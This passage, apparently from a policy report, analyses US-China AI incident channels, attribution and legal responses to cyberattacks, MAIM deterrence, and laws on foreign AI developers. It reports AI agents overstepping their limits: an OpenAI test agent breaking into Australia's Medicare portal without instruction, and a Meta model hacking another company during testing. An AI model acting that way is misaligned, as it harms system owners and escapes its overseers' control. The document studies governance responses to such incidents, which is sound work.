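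Neither government was proposing binding limits. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying before the talks that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that the two governments published afterwards. They match closely except for a few words:

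| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference may be cosmetic. But the word usually means AI that far surpasses people, and an official who read it that way could decide that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent didn't qualify.

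The statements leave that decision open. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define an incident, and that the earlier US proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't have qualified. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that what each side would tell the other is also unclear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

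Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, but did not say they had agreed to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert.

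Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that China's official summary also included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI.

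Bessent gave a more specific account, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If officials later disagreed about what the leaders had promised, they would have no shared text to consult.

Even if the channel works, it will connect only two governments. It would not have carried a warning to Australia about the Medicare portal or to Austria about DseWiki. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so the United States seems unlikely to support an AI equivalent of the IAEA or the WHO soon.

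### What governments don't know

A government can't pass on a warning it never received. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin make this objection to the US-China channel in a Project Syndicate article that appeared in the Slovenian newspaper Delo (2026). No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have such laws. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it neither requires them to report those problems to regulators nor sets a deadline for doing so.

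China has the opposite difficulty. Its government has broad powers over technology companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. Expertise is also a problem in the United States, where the main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. A government that can't assess a report may forward a false alarm or overlook a serious warning.

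Lee and Hedlin's objection is strongest when an agent does something that only its developer can see. Before August, the US government could not have warned Australia about the Medicare portal, because even OpenAI didn't know. It is weaker when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, because the victim's government could then use a channel to ask whether a developer in the other country recognised the activity.

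That would still depend on the developer's cooperation. Only national law can give the other government the power to make companies search their records and answer truthfully. Without that power, a reply of "we know of nothing" might mean only that nobody had checked.

### Silence and distrust

Some governments will know about an incident and keep quiet. A warning is evidence that the state knew about the danger, which could support a due diligence claim against it. It may also reveal how the state's spies found out. If the incident exposed an unknown software flaw, the state may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for its own hacking. The US National Security Agency kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years and told Microsoft only when it feared that someone had stolen the agency's code.

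Other countries can also punish a state for being honest. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly identified and publicly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that reported an incident involving one of its leading AI models might likewise expect other countries to ban the model. An agreement could discourage this by asking states to justify any ban and to limit it to the system at fault.

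Timing can cause problems even when both sides want to disclose an incident. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare break-in before they were ready. A short confidential period would let the victim fix the flaw before potential attackers learned of it, but the period would need a set end date so that nobody could use it to hide the incident.

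A state that receives a warning has reasons to doubt it. A rival could exaggerate a danger to get the state's companies to slow down, or ask for technical details that would help the rival's hackers. It could also order an attack and report it as an accident. A prompt warning is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and the rules should make clear that a warning neither admits responsibility nor rules it out.

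Relations between the United States and China make these suspicions worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that Bessent claimed in his CNBC interview that every AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, since the agent in the Medicare portal was OpenAI's and the group that Anthropic linked to China used Claude. A Chinese official who heard the claim might reasonably wonder whether Washington would treat a warning from China as help or as an admission of guilt.

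A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Regular practice might make refusal less likely. For decades, operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages around the clock, so that the line wouldn't sit unused for months before a real message. The United States and China could test their line too, and also use it to report minor incidents whose details the other side can check. Each would then have some record of the other's accuracy before it had to decide whether to believe a warning about a hospital or a power grid.

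## Choosing a response when the author is uncertain

A government can respond to an attack in several useful ways before it knows who was behind it. For example, Services Australia could take the Medicare portal offline whether the intruder was a foreign spy, a teenager or a company's test agent. Retaliation, however, needs a target. The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much the victim has to know about the attack's author.

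| Response | What the victim has to know | Legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or isolate its own systems | Nothing about the author | None |
| Disable a foreign machine under the plea of necessity | Which machine, but not who is using it | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and no other way to stop it |
| Ask the host company to stop the system | Which company hosts it | None, but the company may refuse |
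| Ask another state for evidence | Where the records probably are | None for asking; a treaty may require an answer |
| Protest | Whom to blame, at least politically | None |
| Expel diplomats or impose sanctions | Whom to blame, at least politically | The step must not breach any obligation |
| Take countermeasures | Which state is legally responsible | An earlier unlawful act by that state |
| Use force in self-defence | Who launched the attack and, on the traditional view, that a state was behind it | An armed attack |

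The quickest way to end an attack by an AI agent is often to ask the company hosting it to cut off the customer's account, which the company can do whether the customer is a spy or the victim of a stolen key. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company may still be able to switch the server off.

Lawyers call expulsions and similar steps retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. In 2022, for example, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after a cyberattack on Albanian government systems. A state can take such steps without legally attributing an attack to anyone, as Stroppa explains in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*. But sanctions that breach a trade treaty or another obligation have to qualify as countermeasures to be lawful.

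### When necessity excuses a drastic response

The plea of necessity can excuse a state's act against a machine even if nobody has identified the machine's user. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The danger doesn't have to result from wrongdoing and could even be a natural disaster.

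Suppose that AI agents on a rented server in a neighbouring country are shutting down hospital computers, and nobody knows who runs them. The victim state wants to break into the server and disable it, and pleads necessity. The plea would fail if the hospitals could end the danger by disconnecting from the internet for an hour, or if the cloud company would turn the server off when asked. It would also fail if the same server ran the neighbour's emergency phone lines, because the victim may not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state that helped cause the danger can't use the plea either. Even if the plea succeeds, the Articles on State Responsibility leave open whether the state owes compensation for the damage.

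The plea of necessity would suit an uninstructed action because it doesn't require a culprit. But the danger must be severe, and the Medicare break-in was far less serious than that. Stroppa also notes that only a few states have mentioned the plea in their official positions on cyberspace. One of them, France, says any action under it must be peaceful.

### Countermeasures and force

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting another state's servers. A wronged state may use it to make the responsible state obey the law, under strict conditions:

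- The target must be a state that has already committed an unlawful act against the victim.
- The aim must be to end that act or obtain reparation, so the countermeasure has to stop once the target complies.
- The effects must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The victim may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The victim must first call on the target to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent.

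After the Medicare break-in, Australia could have taken countermeasures against the United States only if the US government had breached a duty of its own, such as due diligence.

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it disrupts an innocent state's servers, it has itself broken international law, and the innocent state may take countermeasures in return. Expelling the wrong country's diplomats is embarrassing but usually lawful.

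Force in self-defence is lawful only after an armed attack or, on some views, when one is imminent. Lawyers judge whether an operation counts as an armed attack by its scale and effects. One that killed people or destroyed property on a large scale would qualify, while spying and stealing data would not. States disagree about operations that cause economic chaos without physical damage. The response must also be a last resort, use no more force than it takes to end the attack, and come during the attack or soon afterwards. The timing requirement is hard to meet when attribution is slow, as it was after NotPetya.

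The International Court of Justice has described self-defence as a right against attacks by other states. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts would also allow it against private groups, even on the territory of a state that is unable or unwilling to stop them. It is unclear whether a company's accident could count as an armed attack. A state that uses force against the wrong country violates the ban on the use of force, which is probably the most serious mistake it could make in choosing a response.

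Attacks by AI can be fast enough to tempt governments to automate their responses. Stroppa argues that autonomous software could not be trusted with countermeasures, necessity or self-defence, because it couldn't judge legal responsibility or proportionality. It could cautiously handle some retorsion, such as slowing an intruder down or watching it through a decoy system. This conclusion still seems right, although part of the argument is outdated because today's models can weigh the kind of qualitative evidence that Stroppa thought computers couldn't. Mythos 5 mistook a real company's systems for a simulation, and a defensive agent that made a similar mistake could attack an innocent state.

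### How certain a government should be

For most of these responses, the law doesn't say how certain a government has to be. A simple rule is to compare the benefit of acting against the true author, B, with the cost of acting against an innocent party, C. If p is the probability that the suspect is the true author, acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

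With invented values of B = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If waiting causes a loss of 1, perhaps because the attack continues, the threshold falls to (4 − 1)/5, or 60%.

In the earlier example, a payment record that was ten times as likely to exist if group A was guilty raised the probability of A's guilt to 81%, just above the first threshold. If the record had been only nine times as likely, the probability would have been 79%, just below the threshold. Investigators can rarely tell whether a record is nine or ten times as likely, so a government shouldn't let a serious decision depend on such a small difference.

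The rule also shows why harsher responses need better evidence. Wrongly asking a suspect for its logs might do only 0.1 units of harm, which gives a threshold of about 9%, while wrongly bombing a suspect might do 100 units, which raises the threshold to 99%.

But the rule doesn't account for the additional evidence that waiting can produce. Suppose the government is 70% sure, and waiting does 1 unit of harm but is certain to reveal the truth. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 − (0.3 × 4), or −0.5. Waiting and then acting only if the suspect is guilty is worth 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. The government should therefore wait, even though 70% is above the 60% threshold. In this case, it should act immediately only if it is more than 75% sure.

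Escalation makes B hard to estimate. A guilty state might respond to sanctions by attacking a power grid, and punishing it could then do more harm than good, no matter how strong the evidence was.

In a false-flag operation, such as the one before the 2018 Winter Olympics, the attacker frames someone else, which can make the estimated probability that the suspect is guilty badly wrong. If everyone knows that a government retaliates once it is 80% sure, a rival can try to plant enough evidence to start a conflict between that government and a third state. Investigators should therefore ask who would benefit from blaming the obvious suspect, and rely most on evidence that is hard to forge.

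### Deterrence and uninstructed actions

Punishing an attacker can also deter others, but only if they expect to be identified. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a penalty above 20 deters it. If AI reduces that chance to 10%, the penalty must exceed 100. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where satellites can detect a launch and forensic scientists can help trace the source. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could encourage attacks on power grids and water systems by states that expect to escape blame.

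Punishing the wrong party also weakens deterrence. If a state faces a 60% chance of sanctions when it attacks and a 50% chance when it doesn't, it has little reason to hold back. In a 2020 model, Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky found that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, others do too, because the first becomes the most likely suspect. Frequent accidents by AI agents might have a similar effect, since a state that ordered a break-in could more plausibly call it another accident.

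*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States make its threats believable but keep enough flexibility to respond when attribution is disputed. For example, a government could promise to respond to any attack on its hospitals without committing to a deadline or method.

Threatening to punish whoever orders a break-in doesn't prevent actions that an AI takes without instructions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to break into the Medicare portal, so such a threat would have deterred nobody.

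People at OpenAI decided what safeguards to use in the test, and pressure on the company could affect such decisions. Suppose that better isolation would cost a developer $5 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 2%. A purely self-interested company would pay for it only if it expected a break-in to cost more than $62.5 million. Governments can raise that expected cost through compensation claims, lost public contracts or restrictions on the company's products. They would need to show that the agent was the company's and perhaps that the company's precautions were poor, but not that anyone wanted the break-in.

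A victim state could also ask the developer's home state to investigate, secure the logs and require better isolation. If the home state refused, the victim could cooperate less with it on AI, which is lawful unless a treaty requires that cooperation. A small country would have little influence over the United States this way unless other affected countries joined it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

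Some researchers want to deter states from building the most dangerous AI in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival overwhelming power. The argument goes as follows:

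1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals.
2. If that state lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They have the means to stop it, because large data centres are vulnerable to hacking, sabotage and missiles.
5. A state that understands this will expect its project to fail, and so won't attempt it.

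The main warning sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

Sabotage would happen in steps, so that a state could object to a project without starting a war. The last column of the table is a rough guess at what the target would notice.

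| Step | Examples | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages or hacking its staff's phones | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run or making chips fail more often | Faults that could be ordinary bugs |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code or disrupting a data centre's power plant | An attack, but perhaps not the attacker |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | An attack, probably with a traceable source |
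| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening other assets | War, or something close to it |

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance. They also propose building data centres far from cities and discouraging states from fortifying the centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help states avoid sabotaging data centres that run only consumer services.

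MAIM depends heavily on detection, because a rival has to discover an AI project, recognise that it is dangerous and stop it before it succeeds. Attribution matters less, because the saboteur already knows whose project it is attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution at all, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

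An anonymous threat can deter, but attribution still matters once sabotage has happened. If covert sabotage makes a training run fail and the developer blames a bug, the sabotage doesn't serve as a warning. If the developer discovers the sabotage, its government may blame the wrong rival and retaliate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was supposed to prevent that kind of escalation by making each side's intentions clear.

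### Criticisms of MAIM

Detection may be much harder than MAIM assumes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. Senior US officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model it had developed relatively cheaply. The United States could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and thinking that China was close to superintelligence.

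The threshold rule shows why such mistakes could be dangerous. Suppose that stopping a real attempt at domination brings 100 units of benefit and sabotaging a harmless project does 20 units of harm. The threshold is then 20/120, or about 17%, so a state might sabotage a project it thought was probably harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, and that inspections and clear warnings would make them less likely to misjudge a project. This is a good argument for the inspections and warnings, but it doesn't show that states should also prepare for sabotage. Such preparations could make a rival more secretive and detection harder.

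Critics also doubt that MAIM has a clear red line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts the unclear red lines in AI development with the clearer ones in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an intelligence recursion as one red line, and argue that vague threats can work too. As evidence, they note that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. This evidence is fairly weak, because potential attackers might have had other reasons not to try.

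Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and at different speeds in different fields, so there will be no single moment to act. He also thinks the threat of attack isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less might be enough, because the leading projects need enormous data centres and chips from fragile supply chains. Who is right probably depends on how concentrated AI development remains.

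Even a credible threat may not deter a determined state. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in an earlier essay that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tries would also have to spend heavily on protection and face increasingly severe attacks. They add that MAIM could still be useful if it only slowed the project down or led the state to choose less risky methods.

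The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability π. If retaliation would cost the attacker D and the strike has an upfront cost of I, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. At a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 910. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages a first strike, but in this model the loser of a race to human-level AI has no credible way to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. But a state that detects the project too late may not get another chance to stop it.

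International law gives little support to the more violent steps. Training a model isn't in itself unlawful, so it doesn't justify countermeasures. Stroppa notes that most lawyers reject the use of force against threats that aren't yet imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attempt at total domination can be considered an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. Until those norms change, a state that bombed a data centre would probably be breaking the law.

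MAIM might not last long either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects better hardware and algorithms to make any such arrangement temporary, and warns that it could escalate. But it acknowledges that an unrestricted race could escalate too, and that deterrence could allow more time for safety research. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can agree on better verification. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM also assumes states can find a level of AI progress at which stopping a project would still prevent smarter-than-human AI.

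Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in its own AI, monitors the other's progress and makes its society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes reducing the risk of conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience seems the better choice for a government that can't reliably tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, because backup systems and stronger security are useful no matter who attacks. But resilience would do less to stop a reckless state from building an AI it couldn't control.

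### Joint action against private misuse

Rivals may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to limit their own AI. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that has run since 2019. One of them, Kyle Chan, proposes three forms of cooperation between the United States and China:

- Common safety guidelines for AI models would make it harder for an attacker to switch to whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards.
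- The two countries could share information about attempted misuse, including example prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible suspects.
- Emergency contacts could help when a private group disguised its attack as the other country's work.

The third proposal could directly reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong party. In the payment example, suppose group A worked for a foreign government, and that government provided records three times as likely to exist if A was innocent as if it was guilty. The probability that A was responsible would fall from 81% to 59%, below both thresholds. A simple denial would change it much less, because a guilty government would deny involvement too. The channel the two governments agreed on in September could carry such records if the governments extended it to private attacks.

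Zheng Lefeng points out that nuclear non-proliferation relied on controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, widely available and easy to copy. Misusers could turn to a third country, so he wants the United States and China to start with a few shared red lines and then involve the United Nations. He also notes that distrust has made cooperation difficult, and that the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive results.

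Qi Haotian would start with narrow problems, such as attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons, and build trust through small technical exchanges. He warns that restrictions on AI could hold back poorer countries, which often have the least capacity to deal with misuse. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other, and even calls for a political settlement between China and Taiwan.

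Sharing information about suspects also requires agreement on who counts as a suspect. A US company could hardly give China the name of a user whose only offence was to criticise the Chinese government, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi suggests that some Chinese officials might ask for such names. It would be safer to start by sharing information about attempts to make a biological weapon or shut down a hospital, because both governments would regard them as crimes.

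## Regulating developers in other countries

Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI chose to report it. A government that doesn't want to rely on a foreign company's goodwill can pass laws that bind the company. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, so nearly every other government would be regulating companies abroad.

### When a law can apply abroad

International law gives states more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey tried one of the steamer's officers after it reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could try him, because harm on a Turkish ship counted as harm in Turkey. It also said a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission,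 so Turkish police could not have arrested him in France.

A state that wants to regulate a foreign AI developer can usually rely on at least one of these bases:

| Basis | What the state can regulate | The Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Acts that someone carries out or completes within its borders | The agent ran its commands on an Australian government server |
| Effects | Acts abroad that cause substantial harm at home | The harm was small, though the government closed the portal |
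| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they act | This gives the United States power over OpenAI, not Australia |
| Market access | Companies that want to do business in the country | Australia could set conditions for OpenAI's business there |

Jurisdiction based on domestic effects has caused the most argument. American courts applied it to foreign cartels from 1945, and other governments complained for decades. In 2017 the EU's highest court accepted a version limited to effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A break-in that copies a few aggregate figures might not meet that test.

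Market access is often the most useful basis for regulating a foreign developer, because the company can avoid the rule only by giving up customers in that country. But a small country may have too few customers for the company to mind losing them.

Regulators have difficulty enforcing their decisions against companies abroad. If a foreign company ignores a fine, the regulator can seize whatever the company owns locally, but American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, had no office in the EU and said European law didn't apply to it. France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision. Australia's regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to delete Australians' images, then announced in 2024 that it would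 take no further action, although it wasn't clear that the company had obeyed.

OpenAI has more to lose in Australia. The company is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In September, planned data centres in which OpenAI and Anthropic were partners still needed government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026).

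A foreign developer's model is hardest to regulate when people can run it without a company hosting it. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Italians could no longer get the app from the usual app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's open weights and run them.

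### Why nobody prosecuted OpenAI

Distance wasn't the main obstacle to a prosecution over the Medicare break-in. As Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains, Australia's computer offences can apply to conduct abroad that causes harm in Australia. The problem was what a prosecutor would have had to prove. Under section 478.1 of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), a person commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if the person:

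- causes unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it;
- intends to cause the access or modification;
- knows that it is unauthorised.

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says that offences requiring intent or knowledge are hard to apply to AI agents. An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't legally have either. A prosecutor would need to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw.

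Under the Criminal Code, a company can also have the required intent or knowledge if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by running agents without the usual safeguards. But on the evidence published so far, running them that way seems closer to carelessness than to knowing that an agent would enter a system without permission.

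Lawyers might also dispute whether the data was "restricted", which the Code defines as protected by an access control system. The Medicare server carried out commands from the public reporting page without requiring a password. A defence lawyer could argue that no access control protected the data, and a prosecutor could reply that nobody meant the public to read the server's internal files.

No court has considered any of this, because the police never investigated. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they hadn't started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but doesn't say who reached that conclusion. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*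 reports that in September government sources gave the broadcaster ABC their preliminary view that a breach of the law seemed unlikely. When a journalist asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly.

### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said it accepted them all. It did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The planned duties on AI companies are not yet law, but the government intends to put them in a bill in 2027.

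| Question | Law in November 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer tell the government that its agent broke in somewhere? | No general duty | Yes, within a period still to be set |
| Must it let outsiders test its models? | No | Yes, with assessments by the government's AI Safety Institute |
| Does a dedicated AI safety regulator exist? | No | Yes, with power to impose "significant penalties" |
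| Is a break-in that nobody ordered a crime? | Only if a prosecutor can prove the company's intent and knowledge | Perhaps, if Parliament creates a new offence |

Accepting the third and eighth recommendations does not commit the government to legislate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the eighth is that departments consider options for criminal law reform. Albanese went further on reporting, saying that companies would have to do it, but he made no such promise about a new crime.

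Australia already requires some organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to report cyber incidents (CNA, *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*). Those duties help when a victim notices an attack, but Services Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare break-in. The recommended duty would fall on the company whose AI did the damage. Its wording covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it could include the break-in even though the agent took nothing sensitive.

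The fourth recommendation is to protect companies that report promptly, along the lines of Australia's "limited use" rules. Under those rules, a company that tells the national cyber authorities about an attack on its systems gets some assurance that regulators won't use the information against it, though they can still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. Extending this protection to AI developers makes sense, although a company that caused an intrusion has a weaker claim to it than one that suffered one.

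The most novel idea is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do something harmful. A company responsible for developing such a model would be liable if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew about it.

Australia has used this approach for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The analogy to AI is imperfect because a bribery case still involves a person who committed a crime. If the AI offence required the model to have committed hacking, the prosecutor would again have to prove intent. Parliament would therefore have to define harmful AI conduct directly, and decide whether reading aggregate statistics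 counts.

A court would also have to decide what steps are reasonable. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have been impossible for an agent whose task was to look things up online, but OpenAI could have given it copies of public pages or blocked any request that did more than read a page. The court would probably ask why an agent without the usual safeguards had more freedom than that.

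Another gap in the proposed wording is that it covers whoever develops the model but not whoever runs it. While Irregular was testing Meta's model, the model hacked another company, apparently because Irregular's setup was at fault. Under a law aimed only at developers, the authorities would have pursued Meta, which could have argued that hiring a specialist was a reasonable step. The offence could be even stricter for an open-weight developer, who might be held responsible for a stranger's use of a copy years after release.

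Critics differ on how much penalties will change. Walsh thinks AI companies are too rich to deter with fines and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf expects liability to encourage better testing and reporting, but says stopping agents from going rogue is also an engineering problem. Both points seem right, because the threat of prosecution can persuade a company to isolate an unreliable model even though it can't make the model reliable.

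OpenAI and Anthropic may not oppose the reporting duty. In October they told the Australian parliament that they would welcome one and acknowledged that notification was then voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They may find it harder to accept a three-day deadline or a duty to search old records.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia is planning. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators have someone to contact.

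The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules or giving it misleading information.

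An internal test could still fall outside the Act, which generally excludes research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that its agent was part of a laboratory experiment that accidentally reached the real world. The Commission could answer that the agent was a version of a model already on sale, since the Commission's guidelines treat later development of a model as part of its life cycle. The outcome might differ for a completely new model that the company never released.

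The harm may also be too small. In the Act, a serious incident means one that leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

As far as anyone knows, the Medicare break-in did none of these. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more demanding. Under the code, they should send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act doesn't oblige the office to pass the report on to a victim such as Australia.

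### The United States and the California lawsuit

The United States could regulate OpenAI without these jurisdictional difficulties, but Congress has not required AI companies to report safety incidents. Some states have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

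SB 53 covers internal use better than the EU law does. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law would therefore not have required a report on the Medicare portal.

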